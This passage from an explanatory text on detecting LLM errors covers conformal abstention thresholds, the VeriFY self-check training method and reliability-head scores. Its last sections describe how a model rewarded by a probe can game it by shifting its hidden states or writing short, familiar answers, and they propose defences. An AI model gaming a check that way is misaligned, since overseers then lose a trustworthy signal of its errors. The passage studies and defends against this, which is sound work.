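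Better training can't stop a semantic entropy probe from passing consistent errors, which is its main weakness. A consistent error has an entropy of zero, so it gets the same "low" training label as a well-known fact. The more accurately the probe predicts entropy, the more reliably it passes these errors. The probe is therefore a good first stage for a cascade but a poor check to combine with sampling under the "either" rule. Training a head on correctness at least gives consistent errors and well-known facts different labels.

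### An abstention threshold with a guarantee

Once developers have a score, they need a threshold. Conformal methods use graded examples to choose one that limits the error rate, no matter how poor the score is. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls this "certified reliability" and contrasts it with methods that merely work well in tests.

Suppose developers want at most 5% of all questions to receive a wrong answer. A simple procedure has four steps:

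1. Run the model and the head on 999 questions that neither has trained on, and grade the answers.
2. Sort the answers from the highest head score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list to the 50th wrong answer, because 5% of 999 + 1 is 50.
4. Use that answer's score as the threshold, and answer a new question only if its score is higher.

The guarantee holds because the new question, if it comes from the same source as the other 999, is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If we chose a threshold using all 1,000 questions so that it let through at most 50 wrong answers, the new answer would have at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. The real threshold allows only 49 wrong answers among the 999, so it is at least as strict, and the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to the new question is at most 5%.

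That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 70% of questions, about 7% of its answers may be wrong. The guarantee can hold even when the head is useless. If the model is wrong 20% of the time and the head's scores are random, the 50th wrong answer comes after about 250 answers, so the system answers about a quarter of the questions and gets 20% of those wrong. It still meets the limit because those errors are only 5% of all questions.

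The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of 999 questions. For roughly two thirds of these sets, the true rate will be between about 4.3% and 5.7%. Huang develops stricter methods that keep the risk below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 80%, for the set actually used.

The guarantee fails if the inputs shift, because the symmetry it relies on disappears. In an earlier example, 48% of the unfamiliar questions received a wrong answer that the head failed to catch. If such questions grow to a fifth of the total while the rate of uncaught wrong answers on the rest stays at 5%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 48% = 13.6%. The procedure does not detect this increase, so the developers have to grade recent answers and reset the threshold. They also have to do this whenever they change the model. The guarantee also depends on the grader, because it limits only the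 rate of answers that the grader would mark wrong.

Huang applies conformal methods to cascades as well. A small model on a user's device answers only if a statistical test indicates that a large model in the cloud would agree, and the system sends the remaining questions to the cloud. The guarantee concerns agreement with the large model, so it does not protect against the large model's errors.

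### Training the model to check itself

Developers can instead train the model to check its own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriFY, a method that teaches a model to answer a question, ask itself a related one and answer it, and then answer the original question again. The model compares its first and last answers and abstains if they conflict. This resembles a self-compatibility check that the model runs inside a single response.

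Many training examples contain a wrong first answer because the model has to practise rejecting its own mistakes. Training on the full text would also teach it to make those mistakes, so the researchers left false answers out of the training loss but kept the related questions and the final verdicts in it.

VeriFY was compared with two alternatives, using models trained on trivia questions. One alternative trains the model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, and the other samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the share of questions answered right and wrong; the models declined the rest. The VeriFY results are for the version that leaves out only the false answers.

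| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% right, 22.0% wrong | 67.1% right, 32.2% wrong | 79.9% right, 14.8% wrong |
| Refusal training | 64.3% right, 6.9% wrong | 52.9% right, 7.9% wrong | 70.2% right, 9.5% wrong |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% right, 11.3% wrong | 54.9% right, 6.9% wrong | 58.4% right, 2.1% wrong |
| VeriFY | 74.3% right, 9.7% wrong | 60.9% right, 9.8% wrong | 75.0% right, 10.1% wrong |

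On Gemma, VeriFY gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than self-consistency. On the other two models, it gave more of both. Self-consistency is the better choice for those two models if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. On three other question sets, VeriFY with Gemma 2 9B scored 0.5 to 2.1 points out of 100 higher than self-consistency on a measure that combines precision and recall.

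VeriFY is unlikely to solve the problem of consistent errors. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the first answer was right and the last one agreed with it, or the first was wrong and the last one conflicted with it. They discarded cases in which the first answer was wrong and the last one agreed with it, so the training included no errors that the model's own check had missed.

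The training examples also don't transfer well between model families. Qwen2.5 7B declined only 0.3% of questions after training on examples generated by Gemma 2 9B. Because the model outputs either an answer or a refusal, developers can't later adjust how often it refuses by moving a threshold, as they can with a reliability head.

### Using a head's score as a reward

A head's score could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would remove the need to grade every answer. Kirin warned that the model could then learn to raise its score without giving more reliable answers.

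A model rewarded for a high score from the reliability head can raise that score without changing its answers. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the model's hidden state. Training changes the weights that produce h, so it can raise the score by shifting h in the direction of w. Developers can prevent this by having a frozen copy of the original model read each answer and computing the score from the copy's hidden states. The trained model can then affect the score only through what it writes, though it may still learn to write in ways the head scores highly, such as giving short answers or keeping to familiar topics.

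Training a model to pass the head makes the head less useful as a check, even if the model never games it. Suppose training works like a perfect filter, so the model ends up giving only the kinds of answer that the head passes. In the example with 200 wrong answers in 1,000, accuracy rises to 93.5%. But the head misses all 50 wrong answers that remain, so the share of errors it catches falls from 75% to zero.

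The second check then matters more, and so does how much its misses overlap with the head's. If the two checks' misses are independent, self-consistency catches 35 of the 50 errors that the head misses. If 80% of those errors also pass the consistency check, it catches only 10. Developers who train on a head's score should therefore keep at least one different check out of the reward, and have people regularly grade a sample of the answers that pass both.
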